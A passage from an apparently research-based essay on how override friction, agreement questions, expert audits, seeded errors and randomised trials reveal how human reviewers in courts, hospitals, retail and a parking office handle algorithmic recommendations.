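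### Two-word reasons in Kentucky

Kentucky judges could override the 2011 bail law's lenient recommendations by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". Albright found that the recommendations had a large effect in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk, but across all defendants, judges continued to override them very often.

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used records of more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. If judges had always followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without money bail, but only about 29% were at the first decision. Judges therefore went against the recommendation for at least 61 of every 100 defendants, or about two-thirds of those who were supposed to be released under the law.

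Bail decisions changed sharply when the law took effect, but the share of defendants released from jail before trial rose only slightly. Over the following years, judges drifted back towards their old habits. Missed court dates and new offences before trial also increased a little. Friction doesn't easily explain the drift, because the override procedure stayed the same. Judges may have learned that nobody would challenge a stock reason, or publicity around the new law may have faded.

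Requiring a reason did not prevent unequal treatment either. In an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. A judge can just as easily give "flight risk" as the reason for a defendant of either race. Requiring reasons can restrain bias only if someone reads them and compares how judges apply them, and even then the same words can cover very different cases.

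These three rules also push people towards different kinds of mistake.

| System | What a person has to do to depart from it | What tends to happen if the person takes the easier course |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office's IPIC | Choose a reason and explain it | Staff consider the recommended immigration action |
| Allegheny's highest scores | Get a supervisor's approval | The county investigates a family |
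| Kentucky's lenient recommendations | State a brief reason | The defendant goes home without paying bail |

Policymakers may have good reasons to make one kind of decision harder. Kentucky asked judges to give reasons when they were harsher than the recommendation, which protects defendants from unexplained detention. Allegheny made it harder for screeners to decide against investigating a family, presumably because a missed case of abuse can be fatal. Both policies deliberately accept more of one kind of error to reduce another, so a fall in overrides may be what their designers wanted, but it does not mean that the judge or the screener agrees with the recommendation.

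### How good are the overrides?

Defenders of such rules usually argue that people override too often and for weak reasons. If so, making them stop and explain should improve decisions, as it did for the parking reviewer who overrode too often. Some of the best evidence that overrides can be poor comes from hiring.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green (best), yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Introducing the test increased how long new employees stayed by about 15%, which matters to the companies because people in these jobs often leave within months and replacements must be recruited and trained.

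Hoffman, Kahn and Li then looked for exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Suppose two managers each have ten green and ten yellow applicants for ten jobs. One hires all the greens, and the other hires six greens and four yellows. If the second manager spotted something the test missed, her hires should stay at least as long as the first manager's. In the data, managers who made more exceptions had hires who left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in the exception rate was associated with stays about 5% shorter.

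Managers who make many exceptions might have worse jobs to offer, so Hoffman, Kahn and Li compared similar groups of applicants. They also looked at green applicants whom managers had passed over and hired later. These applicants tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them. Length of stay does not measure how well someone works, but where the companies recorded output, the exceptions did not seem to produce better workers either.

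Bail decisions are harder to evaluate because a defendant who is in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody can observe whether the judge was right to detain them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang relied on the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have detained, and how those people behave helps to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers then compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

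Without that last step, a judge who released hardly anyone would look accurate, because few defendants would be free to offend. With it, nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the rest did better on both accuracy and fairness. These better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic recent events, such as a released defendant's arrest for a serious crime.

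Retail managers may know about a new fashion or a competitor's closure before it shows up in the sales data. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested whether a car-parts retailer made more profit when its merchants could override its software than when the software's choice stood. On average, the overrides lowered profitability by 5.77%.

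The merchants' overrides raised profits for products whose sales were still growing and lowered them for mature products. This makes sense because software that learns from past sales has plenty of data on a brake pad that has sold steadily for ten years, but very little on a part that fits a recently launched car. Banning all overrides would have raised the retailer's profits on average, but it would also have lost the merchants' knowledge where it was most useful. The retailer could do better by letting merchants override freely for new products and restricting overrides for mature ones.

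### Which overrides does a form remove?

Even if most overrides are bad, making them harder won't necessarily reduce errors, because the effect of requiring a form depends on which overrides it prevents. Suppose reviewers in an agency make 100 overrides, of which 40 correct an error and 60 create one. The agency would have 20 fewer errors with no overrides. It introduces a form, and the number of overrides falls to 60.

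| Which 40 overrides disappear | Errors corrected | Errors created | Net effect of the remaining overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly bad ones (30 bad, 10 good) | 30 | 30 | No change in errors |
| A random selection (24 bad, 16 good) | 24 | 36 | 12 more errors |
| Mostly good ones (10 bad, 30 good) | 10 | 50 | 40 more errors |

The last row is plausible, even though strong evidence should make people readier to fill in a form, because requiring written reasons favours overrides that are easy to explain. A hiring manager who is sure he can judge character from a handshake will readily write a paragraph about it, and people with settled prejudices often have explanations ready. A caseworker who notices that something in a file doesn't fit may be right and still find it hard to put into words.

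None of the three studies (Hoffman, Kahn and Li; Angelova, Dobbie and Yang; Kesavan and Kushwaha) tested a form requiring written reasons for overrides. Their results show that an organisation might gain from fewer overrides, but not that requiring reasons would preserve the good ones. In the bail study, most of the judges made poor overrides and a few made good ones. If the majority are more stubborn than those few, a form could deter the judges whose overrides were helping.

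Evidence from sales forecasting more directly supports the idea that friction filters out weak overrides. Planners in many companies start with a computer's forecast and adjust it by hand. For *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while smaller ones often reduced it. A planner who changes a forecast from 1,000 units to 1,020 is probably reacting to noise, whereas one who changes it to 2,000 may know about a promotion.

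A form would probably deter small adjustments more than large ones, because planners have less to gain from small ones. Fildes and colleagues also found that upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones. A form would do less about this problem, because the planners were too optimistic and could easily write down a reason for their optimism.

Goodwin's *Improving the Voluntary Integration of Statistical Forecasts and Judgment* (2000) describes a laboratory experiment in which people forecast sales that were affected by occasional special events. When they were asked to state explicitly that they wanted to change the computer's forecast, and why, they made fewer harmful changes but kept making the useful ones. Supporters of written reasons hope for this result, but the special events in the experiment were visible and easy to name, and nobody risked annoying a manager.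 The result may not apply to a caseworker whose suspicion is correct but too vague to explain easily.

Requiring a supervisor's approval adds a second opinion, which a form does not. Suppose a supervisor approves 90% of the good overrides and half of the bad ones. Of the 40 good and 60 bad overrides in the example, 36 and 30 go through, so the agency has six fewer errors than if nobody overrode anything. But if the reviewers dislike asking and do not submit half of the good ones, only 18 good overrides go through, along with the same 30 bad ones, and the agency has 12 more errors than with no overrides. The supervisor judges requests equally well in both cases, but would never see the overrides that reviewers did not submit.

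Supervisors can also make the same mistakes as their staff. American federal probation officers use a risk assessment to decide how closely to supervise people, and they need a supervisor's approval to depart from it. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) found that officers overrode about one classification in ten, nearly always to put someone in a higher category. The changes made the categories worse at predicting who would reoffend. Many followed standing policies, such as those for people convicted of sex offences, so they do not reflect only the officers' own judgement. Closer supervision may also have prevented some offences, which would make the overrides look less accurate than they were. Still, an approval step seems to do little against an error that the whole organisation prefers, since a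 supervisor who approves extra caution takes little personal risk.

### Being answerable for a decision

Forms and approvals make people answerable to someone, which can change how carefully they think as well as how often they override. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested the effect of accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, using a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems that the aid had failed to report, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions, than those who were not accountable for either.

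The participants in that experiment were answerable for being right whether or not they followed the aid, whereas a rule that requires reasons only for overrides makes people answerable for disagreeing. A caseworker who accepts a bad recommendation never has to explain why, so the rule gives her no reason to check recommendations more carefully. She may even check them less carefully, because finding a problem would mean writing about it.

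In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed decades of experiments and concluded that accountability encourages careful thought only under fairly narrow conditions. People need to know that they will have to justify themselves before they form an opinion. Their audience needs to be well informed, want accuracy and care about how they reached their decision, and they must not know which answer it prefers. When people do know, they tend to shift towards that answer. An organisation that requires an explanation only for overrides strongly hints that it prefers people to accept the system's recommendation.

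An organisation can have other reasons for wanting explanations. Explanations may reveal a faulty rule in the software, and a person affected by a decision may be entitled to know why an official departed from usual practice. Neither purpose requires the explanation to come before the override takes effect. The Home Office could let a caseworker reject a recommendation with one click and ask about a sample of rejections at the end of the week. It would get fewer explanations, but the caseworker would be less likely to accept a recommendation just to avoid the form. She would also remember the case less clearly, which matters if her reason lay in a detail of the file.

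### Making it harder to accept

Designers can put friction on the other side and make people work before they accept a recommendation. In the earlier model of the parking reviewer, only overriding had a cost. If accepting has a cost too, she overrides when the probability p that the recommendation is wrong satisfies

p > ½ [1 + (kₒ − kₐ) / L]

Suppose a user minds writing a reason 0.4 times as much as making an error of either kind. If she has to write one only when she overrides, she will override only when she is at least 70% sure that the recommendation is wrong. If she has to write one for either choice, the requirement doesn't affect her decision, and the threshold is 50%. If she has to write one only when she accepts, the threshold falls to 30%, and most of the extra overrides will be mistakes.

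Requiring a reason for both accepting and overriding therefore removes the bias, at least in the model, but it takes far more time. The caseworker with 60 recommendations a day would spend two hours writing. She would also soon start pasting in the same sentence, as doctors do with drug alerts. Requiring a reason for a random tenth of all her decisions would take only about 12 minutes a day, and accepting a recommendation still wouldn't spare her any writing.

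Most experiments have instead put the effort before the recommendation appears. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people look at pictures of meals and choose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an answer, and was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw its suggestion at once with an explanation. Others met one of three obstacles:

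- They had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's.
- They saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked to ask for it.
- They had to wait 30 seconds for it.

Buçinca and colleagues call these obstacles cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine for methods that interrupt quick, automatic thinking. Taken together, the obstacles led people to follow the AI's wrong suggestions less often than when they saw only a suggestion and an explanation. People liked the most effective designs least. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the obstacles helped least with those who were perhaps most inclined to accept suggestions without checking them.

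None of the three designs made accepting a suggestion harder, and once it was on the screen, participants could follow or reject it with equal effort. The obstacles gave participants time to form a view, which could change both what they noticed and how much evidence they wanted. A form that asks people to justify an override comes too late to have this effect on anyone who has already decided to accept the suggestion.

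Delaying the advice can also make people too reluctant to take it. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined animal X-rays with help from an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with them, whether the AI was right or wrong. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They may have wanted to defend their first answer. Recording that answer did not make the task take longer, so time is a weak objection to this design. But some of the extra disagreements were wrong, so an organisation couldn't count them all as better oversight.

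Another approach is to reduce the effort of checking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes gave wrong answers. People followed the wrong answers more often when the maze or the explanation was hard to work through, and less often when they could earn more for being right. They seemed to weigh the effort of checking against what they stood to gain.

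This suggests that an office where staff accept nearly every recommendation could try making the recommendations easier to check. If a caseworker needs ten minutes to find the documents behind a recommendation, an extra form for acceptances will mostly add typing. Putting the documents next to the recommendation could cut the time to one minute, and she might then find errors she previously had no practical way to see. The override rate would then rise even if the form for rejections stayed the same.

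## How can a reviewer's judgement be recorded apart from the override?

An alert told Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in Sacramento, that one of her patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review, she was sure the software hadn't accounted for the patient's leukaemia. But hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol, and she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert. If a nurse in her position follows the protocol, the log shows an acceptance, so the hospital has to record her opinion separately to learn that she disagreed.

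A study could ask the reviewer for her assessment before the alert appears, or ask afterwards whether she agrees with the alert. It could also have experts judge a sample of cases again, or plant false alerts to see which reviewers notice them.

### Asking before the advice

The reviewer records her own answer before seeing the system's, and then gives a final answer. Comparing her first answers with the system's shows how often they disagree when neither has influenced the other.

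In the X-ray experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, eight of the 19 veterinary radiologists recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's. Each checked 40 images of dogs for 33 possible findings, which produced 10,560 first answers in total. After seeing the AI's answers, they changed only 70, equal to about 5% of their initial disagreements with it. Their final answers matched the AI's on 89% of findings, so their first answers must have differed from it on 11–12%. The radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start differed from it on only 9%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, seeing the advice immediately removed perhaps a fifth of the disagreements.

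Even these first answers were an imperfect record of judgement. Every answer started at "no" with a likelihood of 0%, and the radiologists left about three-quarters of the likelihoods at 0%. Most findings were absent, but a radiologist who was certain of that would have left the same record as one who skipped the question. Recording an answer first also shifts the extra effort from overriding the AI to following it, because the radiologist then has to change an entry to follow the AI.

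This method's main weakness is that it doesn't show what reviewers would think after considering the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10 datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people and the AI judged separately, they disagreed in about a third of cases. When people then saw the AI's opposing answer, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. In 100 typical cases, that means about 34 disagreements before the advice and 24 after it. If the ten reversals were genuine changes of mind, the count before the advice is about two-fifths higher than the number of cases people would want to override.

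Reviewers may sometimes change their answer without changing their judgement. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that people who received advice from several AIs switched to the majority's answer more often when the AIs all agreed, and attributed this partly to pressure to conform.

Asking reviewers for probabilities can reveal shifts that a yes-or-no answer misses, such as a drop from 90% to 60% sure that the system is wrong. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people stated how likely each possible answer was before and after they talked to a language model. But people often repeat their last number. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examined 7,200 occasions on which people learned whether an AI had been right and then restated how strongly they expected it to be right in future. The number did not change in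 67.3% of cases. Those people may have learned nothing, rounded their answer, or not bothered to report a small change.

An organisation can also measure independent judgement without asking anyone to answer twice by comparing people who see the advice with people who don't. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports that when an AI suggested poor treatment plans, 17.8% of clinicians chose one, compared with 1.8% of clinicians working without the AI. About 16 in 100 clinicians therefore chose a plan they would probably not have chosen alone, but the comparison doesn't show which clinicians they were.

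Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, did something similar in early 2025 with an AI that checks clinicians' notes for mistakes. For half of its clinicians, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, found that about 40% of these clinicians' visits ended with a serious ("red") alert outstanding. At first the share was about the same for clinicians with the alerts switched on, which suggests they only sometimes saw the alerts or acted on them. The figure doesn't show whether a clinician missed an alert, left it unread or rejected it. The share in this group fell to 20% after Penda fixed slow software, coached clinicians and began telling them how they ranked against colleagues. Because the ranking also made it less comfortable to leave an alert unresolved, the fall doesn't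 show how many clinicians had come to agree with the AI.

All these comparisons fail if reviewers see the system's answer before recording their own. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could already see the AI's label of "normal" or "not normal" in their list of cases. Some read the "normal" scans in the AI software and then switched to other software for the rest.

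### Asking whether the reviewer agrees

The interface can display the question "Do you agree with this recommendation?" after the reviewer has acted. Either answer takes one click, needs no explanation and has no effect on the case.

| | Followed the system | Overrode the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed** | Ordinary acceptance | Override for another reason, such as lack of time |
| **Disagreed** | Disagreed but did not override | Disagreement that the reviewer acted on |

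An override log combines the two cells on the left. The lower cell includes the nurse who follows a protocol she thinks is wrong, and its size is the best direct measure of how much disagreement goes unlogged because overriding is difficult. It may also include people who disagreed but assumed the system knew better, and would have followed it even if overriding were easy.

*We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026) describes software in daily use at a group of hospitals. It warned doctors when a patient was at high risk of dying and prompted them to discuss what care the patient wanted. Doctors could mark whether they agreed with the alert, and the researchers separately checked whether the doctors recorded such a discussion, referred the patient to palliative care or changed the instructions about resuscitation. The doctors disagreed with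 15.7% of the 1,830 alerts they answered. All three actions were much more common when they agreed. In an ordinary log, a doctor who agreed but never found time for the discussion would look the same as one who thought the alert was wrong.

The doctors' answers record opinions, which may be mistaken. Keeping only the warnings that the doctor agreed with predicted deaths about as well as raising the software's threshold from 25% to 50%. Both methods were only slightly better than chance.

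If answering is optional, the people who answer may not be typical. Penda's clinicians could give each AI response a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They rated 12.5% of 155,450 responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive. Clinicians therefore rated 12% of all responses positively and 0.7% negatively. Because the rest were unrated, the share that clinicians disliked could in principle be anywhere from 0.7% to 88%. Requiring an answer for a small random sample of cases would be more informative than inviting one for every case.

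Getting honest answers is harder, because even an answer that takes one click can put the reviewer at personal risk. Clinicians interviewed for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with an AI, especially if the hospital kept the AI's recommendations on record. "Disagreed but did not override" is the most important answer to record, but reviewers may have the most reason to lie about it, because it leaves evidence that they thought the system was wrong and went along with it anyway.

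Reviewers might also exaggerate their disagreement to look independent. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers replaced their own answer with an AI's in 30.5% of cases, but in only 26.2% when others could see how much they relied on it. An organisation can reduce both problems by hiding individual answers from managers and reporting only totals, though it may not be able to promise that a court will never ask for the individual answers.

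The question can also change the behaviour it measures. A reviewer who expects it after every case may read the files more carefully, which would raise both her disagreement and her overrides. Asking about a random tenth of cases limits this effect. If the office's override rate still rises from 4% to 6% in the month the questions begin, some of the recorded disagreement is probably caused by the question.

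Asking a reviewer for her judgement after she decides keeps the question from influencing her decision, but if she accepted a recommendation to save time, she may then persuade herself that she agreed with it. The difficulty of overriding may also have changed her opinion earlier, just as people judged moving dots differently after pushing a stiff handle.

### Having experts judge a sample again

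Independent experts can decide a random sample of cases without knowing what the system recommended or what the reviewer did. The sample has to include accepted recommendations, because any errors the reviewer missed will be among them.

The careful parking reviewer from the earlier example overrode 62 of 1,000 recommendations and left 54 errors among the 938 she accepted. An expert who checks all 62 overrides will find 16 bad ones and none of the 54 missed errors. If the expert also checks 100 randomly chosen acceptances and finds six errors, the council can estimate that the reviewer missed about 56. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26 to 117.

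Checking every case in which the person and the system disagree would not catch every error either. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was wrong in 23 of every 100 cases. People judging separately disagreed with it in only 13 of those 23 and made the same mistake in the other 10 or so.

In the Penda study, 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had seen the AI's alerts. They found errors in 46.2% of diagnoses and 68.1% of treatments when the AI's final response was red, and in 20.5% of diagnoses and 33.6% of treatments when it was green, meaning that the AI had no concerns. An audit limited to visits with alerts would have missed all the errors in visits where the final response was green.

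However, experts often disagree with each other. Two physicians rated 1,387 of the visits, and their agreement about whether there was an error had a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The physicians saw only the notes, and clinicians with the AI wrote longer ones, so fuller records may explain some of the better ratings those clinicians received.

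Unreliable experts can make a good reviewer look careless. Suppose that 5% of accepted decisions are wrong, and that an expert recognises 80% of the wrong ones but also marks 10% of the right ones as wrong. The expert will report errors in 13.5% of acceptances, and about 70% of those decisions will be correct. Using more experts per case helps. Fogliato and colleagues used the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists for each image, but few offices could afford that.

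Expert review also can't show why a reviewer accepted a bad recommendation. She may have agreed with it, failed to read the file, or noticed the error and decided that the override form wasn't worth the trouble.

### Planting known errors

With seeded errors, the organisation knows the right answer in advance. It records whether the reviewer overrides each error, and stops the error from taking effect.

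Airport security routinely records whether screeners spot fictional threats inserted into their X-ray images. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these threats. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

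The fake threats have to look real, or people may learn to recognise them without getting better at finding actual threats. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the airport's doctored images, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to bags.

The number of seeded errors also matters. Airport screeners miss more threats when threats are rare, because they need stronger evidence before they stop a bag, and airports add fictional threats partly to counteract this. An office that seeds many errors for one week may therefore find its reviewers more vigilant during that week than afterwards.

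Tests with planted errors can reveal mistakes that people's opinions of a system do not. The medical reference company Epocrates summarises a 2025 experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-written replies to patients, some containing planted errors. The doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, yet 75% considered the drafts safe. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's mistakes faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

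A missed seed has at least three possible causes: the reviewer didn't look properly, didn't know enough to recognise the error, or recognised it but was deterred by the difficulty of overriding. The dangerous command in Anthropic's test of Claude Code could have got through for any of these reasons. *Keeping an Eye on AI* similarly divides error detection into identifying the fault and deciding whether to override.

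Having reviewers judge the same case without the system helps to show whether they accept its errors because they can't judge the case themselves. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked a bulging artery where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated the scans it falsely marked as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. They could usually read these scans correctly on their own, so ignorance can't explain most of the change. Very experienced readers rated the scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI, though there were too few readers to conclude much about experience in general.

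*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a larger test, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Many radiologists followed wrong suggestions even though these were far more common than in most working systems, which gave them unusually good reason to become suspicious.

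Neither experiment asked readers whether they privately disagreed with the suggestion they followed. Adding the agreement question to a seeded test would show whether reviewers do this. If a reviewer accepts a planted error but says she disagrees with it, she noticed it and accepted it because of friction or deference to the system. If she says she agrees, an auditor can show her the case again, tell her it contains an error and ask her to find it. If she finds it, she probably hadn't looked properly the first time; otherwise, she may need training or better information.

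### An illustrative audit of 200 cases

The figures in this example are invented. The parking office handles 2,000 appeals in a month, and the council hides 40 wrong recommendations among them. Reviewers record in the software whether they agree with the recommendation for each of the 40 planted errors and for 160 randomly chosen real cases. They always do this after submitting their decision, and only an outside auditor sees the answers.

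| | Real cases | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed and accepted | 136 | 12 |
| Disagreed but accepted | 14 | 10 |
| Disagreed and overrode | 8 | 18 |
| Agreed but overrode | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **160** | **40** |

In the real cases, the override rate was 6.3% (10 of 160), but reviewers disagreed with 13.8% of the recommendations (22 of 160). They acted on only eight of those 22 disagreements.

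The reviewers noticed 28 of the 40 planted errors but overrode only 18, so a test that counted only overrides would put the number missed at 22 instead of 12. A simpler rejection form might lead reviewers to override some of the ten they noticed but let through, but it wouldn't help with the 12 that nobody noticed. When the auditor showed reviewers those 12 files again, they found the error in seven and couldn't find it in five. The council might therefore give reviewers more time per file, which could help with the seven, and train them on the rules behind the other five.

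A sample of this size leaves wide margins. The 95% confidence intervals are:

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate in real cases | 6.3% | 3–11% |
| Stated disagreement in real cases | 13.8% | 9–20% |
| Disagreements that reviewers did not act on | 64% | 43–80% |
| Planted errors that reviewers noticed | 70% | 55–82% |
| Planted errors that reviewers overrode | 45% | 31–60% |

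The first two intervals overlap, but both measures come from the same 160 cases. Reviewers disagreed without overriding in 14 of those cases and overrode without disagreeing in only two. A split that uneven would rarely arise by chance, so the council can be fairly confident that reviewers disagree more often than they override, but not about the size of the difference.

The intervals also assume that the cases are independent, but one stubborn or hurried reviewer can affect dozens of them. If five reviewers each handled 32 of the real cases, and decisions by the same reviewer were even slightly correlated (0.05), the 160 cases would provide only about as much information as 63 independent ones. The audit also can't establish whether the 22 disagreements were right, which would take expert review, or whether the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones.

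Suppose the council then simplifies the form and repeats the audit, and reviewers override 24 of 40 planted errors instead of 18. Chance could easily produce a rise of this size in such small audits. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 45% to 60%, the council would need about 170 planted errors in each audit.

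## What can be learned by changing the cost of overriding?

An organisation with one interface and one override rate cannot tell how much friction has lowered the rate. In the earlier example, the careful parking reviewer overrides 6.2% of recommendations without having to fill in a form, and her over-eager colleague overrides 7.0% when he has to fill one in. Their rates are almost the same, even though the form prevents more than two-thirds of the overrides he would otherwise make.

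The override rate depends on how often reviewers disagree with the system and how often they act on it when they do. More data from the same screen would make the estimate of the rate more precise but would not separate these two factors.

If the council shortens the form and the override rate rises from 6% to 9%, the longer form was discouraging overrides in at least 3% of cases. The shorter form may discourage some overrides too, so the full rate of disagreement is still unknown. But the council can use the comparison to find out whether the discouraged overrides would have been right.

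### Showing the form at random

Suppose the council shows the form for a random half of 2,000 appeals, and experts then check every override. The table gives the averages the earlier model predicts.

| Per 1,000 cases | No form | Form | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer: overrides | 62.2 | 14.5 | 47.7 |
| Careful reviewer: errors caught | 46.1 | 13.6 | 32.5 |
| Over-eager reviewer: overrides | 226.9 | 70.5 | 156.4 |
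| Over-eager reviewer: errors caught | 84.1 | 50.0 | 34.1 |

The share of discouraged overrides that would have been right is the drop in errors caught divided by the drop in overrides. This is (46.1 − 13.6) / (62.2 − 14.5), or 68%, for the careful reviewer and (84.1 − 50.0) / (226.9 − 70.5), or 22%, for the over-eager one.

If missing a wrong recommendation is as bad as overturning a right one, friction does harm when this share is above 50%. The form therefore makes her decisions worse and his better. If a missed error is c times as bad, the break-even share is 1 / (1 + c). When c is 4, the break-even share is 20%, and the form makes even the over-eager reviewer's decisions slightly worse.

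Auditing the overrides under only one version would not give the same answer. Of the careful reviewer's overrides, 74% are right without the form and 94% with it, but neither figure is the share that would have been right among the overrides she gave up. The experiment also saves work. Because random assignment made the two halves alike, the experts don't have to search the acceptances for missed errors. With 1,000 independent cases in each half, the 95% confidence interval around 68% runs from about 53% to 83%.

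Economists use this calculation to study the effects of social programmes. Imbens and Angrist (1994) proved in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* that, under certain conditions, it gives the average effect for people whose behaviour the random influence changed. One of their examples is the Vietnam-era draft lottery, in which men with low numbers were more likely to serve. Comparing earnings by lottery number gives the effect of service on men who served only because their number was low, not on those who would have volunteered anyway. Similarly, the 68% applies only to overrides that this form discourages, and having to ring a supervisor might discourage different ones.

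### What the estimate assumes

The comparison assumes that the form affects results only by changing whether people override. Workarounds break this assumption. Suppose the careful reviewer accepts ten wrong recommendations to uphold a fine because of the form, then waives the payments. Counting the waivers, she has corrected 23.6 errors with the form, not 13.6, and has departed from the software 24.5 times. The share of prevented overrides that would have corrected errors then falls from 68% to 60%.

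Friction can also change how people think about a case. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), every added obstacle increased the workload of people writing with a chatbot. Some put the extra effort into their writing, but others found it interfered with their reasoning. If the parking form distracts reviewers, they may miss errors they would otherwise have seen, and the council would wrongly count these as errors the reviewers noticed but let through.

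The calculation also requires that the form never causes an override. A reviewer who suspects that the form protects a faulty rule might override more often when she sees it. For the same reason, the council can't simply compare a strict reviewer with a lenient one. Imbens and Angrist give the example of two officials who admit applicants to a programme at different rates. The calculation works only if the more generous official would admit everyone the stricter one admits, which is unlikely when they weigh several criteria differently.

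*Testing Local Average Treatment Effect Assumptions* (Mourifié and Wan, 2014) shows that data can sometimes reveal that the assumptions are false. In the parking office, if the assumptions hold, the form should not increase either right or wrong overrides. If wrong overrides rose from 16 to 40 per 1,000 with the form, at least one assumption would be false. Passing this check would not prove that the assumptions hold.

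### When people get used to the friction

One case can affect how a reviewer handles the next. If she sees the form in a random half of her cases, she may become more willing to accept recommendations in the other half too, and the comparison would then understate the form's effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) shows that the way researchers assign cases to judges can cause such underestimates.

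The council could instead assign the form by reviewer, but reviewers' behaviour also changes as they get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with changes in behaviour over time. They propose a design in which some people always have the assistance, some never have it, and the rest start or stop at different times. This design would also suit a trial that varies how hard it is to override the system.

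Suppose that in week 8, reviewers who have never had the form override 6% of recommendations, those who first get it that week override 3%, and those who have had it since week 1 override 4%. The form then lowers the override rate by three percentage points at first, and the rate rises by one point as reviewers get used to it. If reviewers who have just lost the form override 5%, using it has left them with some habit of accepting recommendations. An eight-week trial with weekly changes needs at least 16 reviewers to put one on each schedule, and many more for precise results.

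### Blocking overrides at random

An organisation can also allow overrides and then cancel some of them at random. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues did this at Zalando, an online fashion retailer where an algorithm sets prices and managers can lower them (*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, 2024).

The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. It included only the half of the managers' discounts that software predicted would do worst, and blocking these raised profits. The second experiment covered the whole range of discounts in eight countries. Among products for which managers had set a discount, blocking it cut revenue by 38% but did not significantly change profit on average. However, blocking the discounts that the software rated above the median reduced profits.

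Randomly blocking overrides measures what they are worth, but not which ones managers would give up if overriding took more effort. Zalando blocked discounts at random, whereas managers who faced a long form would probably drop the ones they cared about least. The managers who proposed the discounts in the first experiment also did not know about it, so they could not respond by proposing different ones, as they might have if they had faced a form.

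### Making acceptance the harder choice

To estimate how often reviewers disagree with recommendations, the council could require a written reason for rejecting them in a random half of cases and for accepting them in the other half. Reviewers might, for example, reject 5% of recommendations when rejecting requires a reason and 30% when accepting does.

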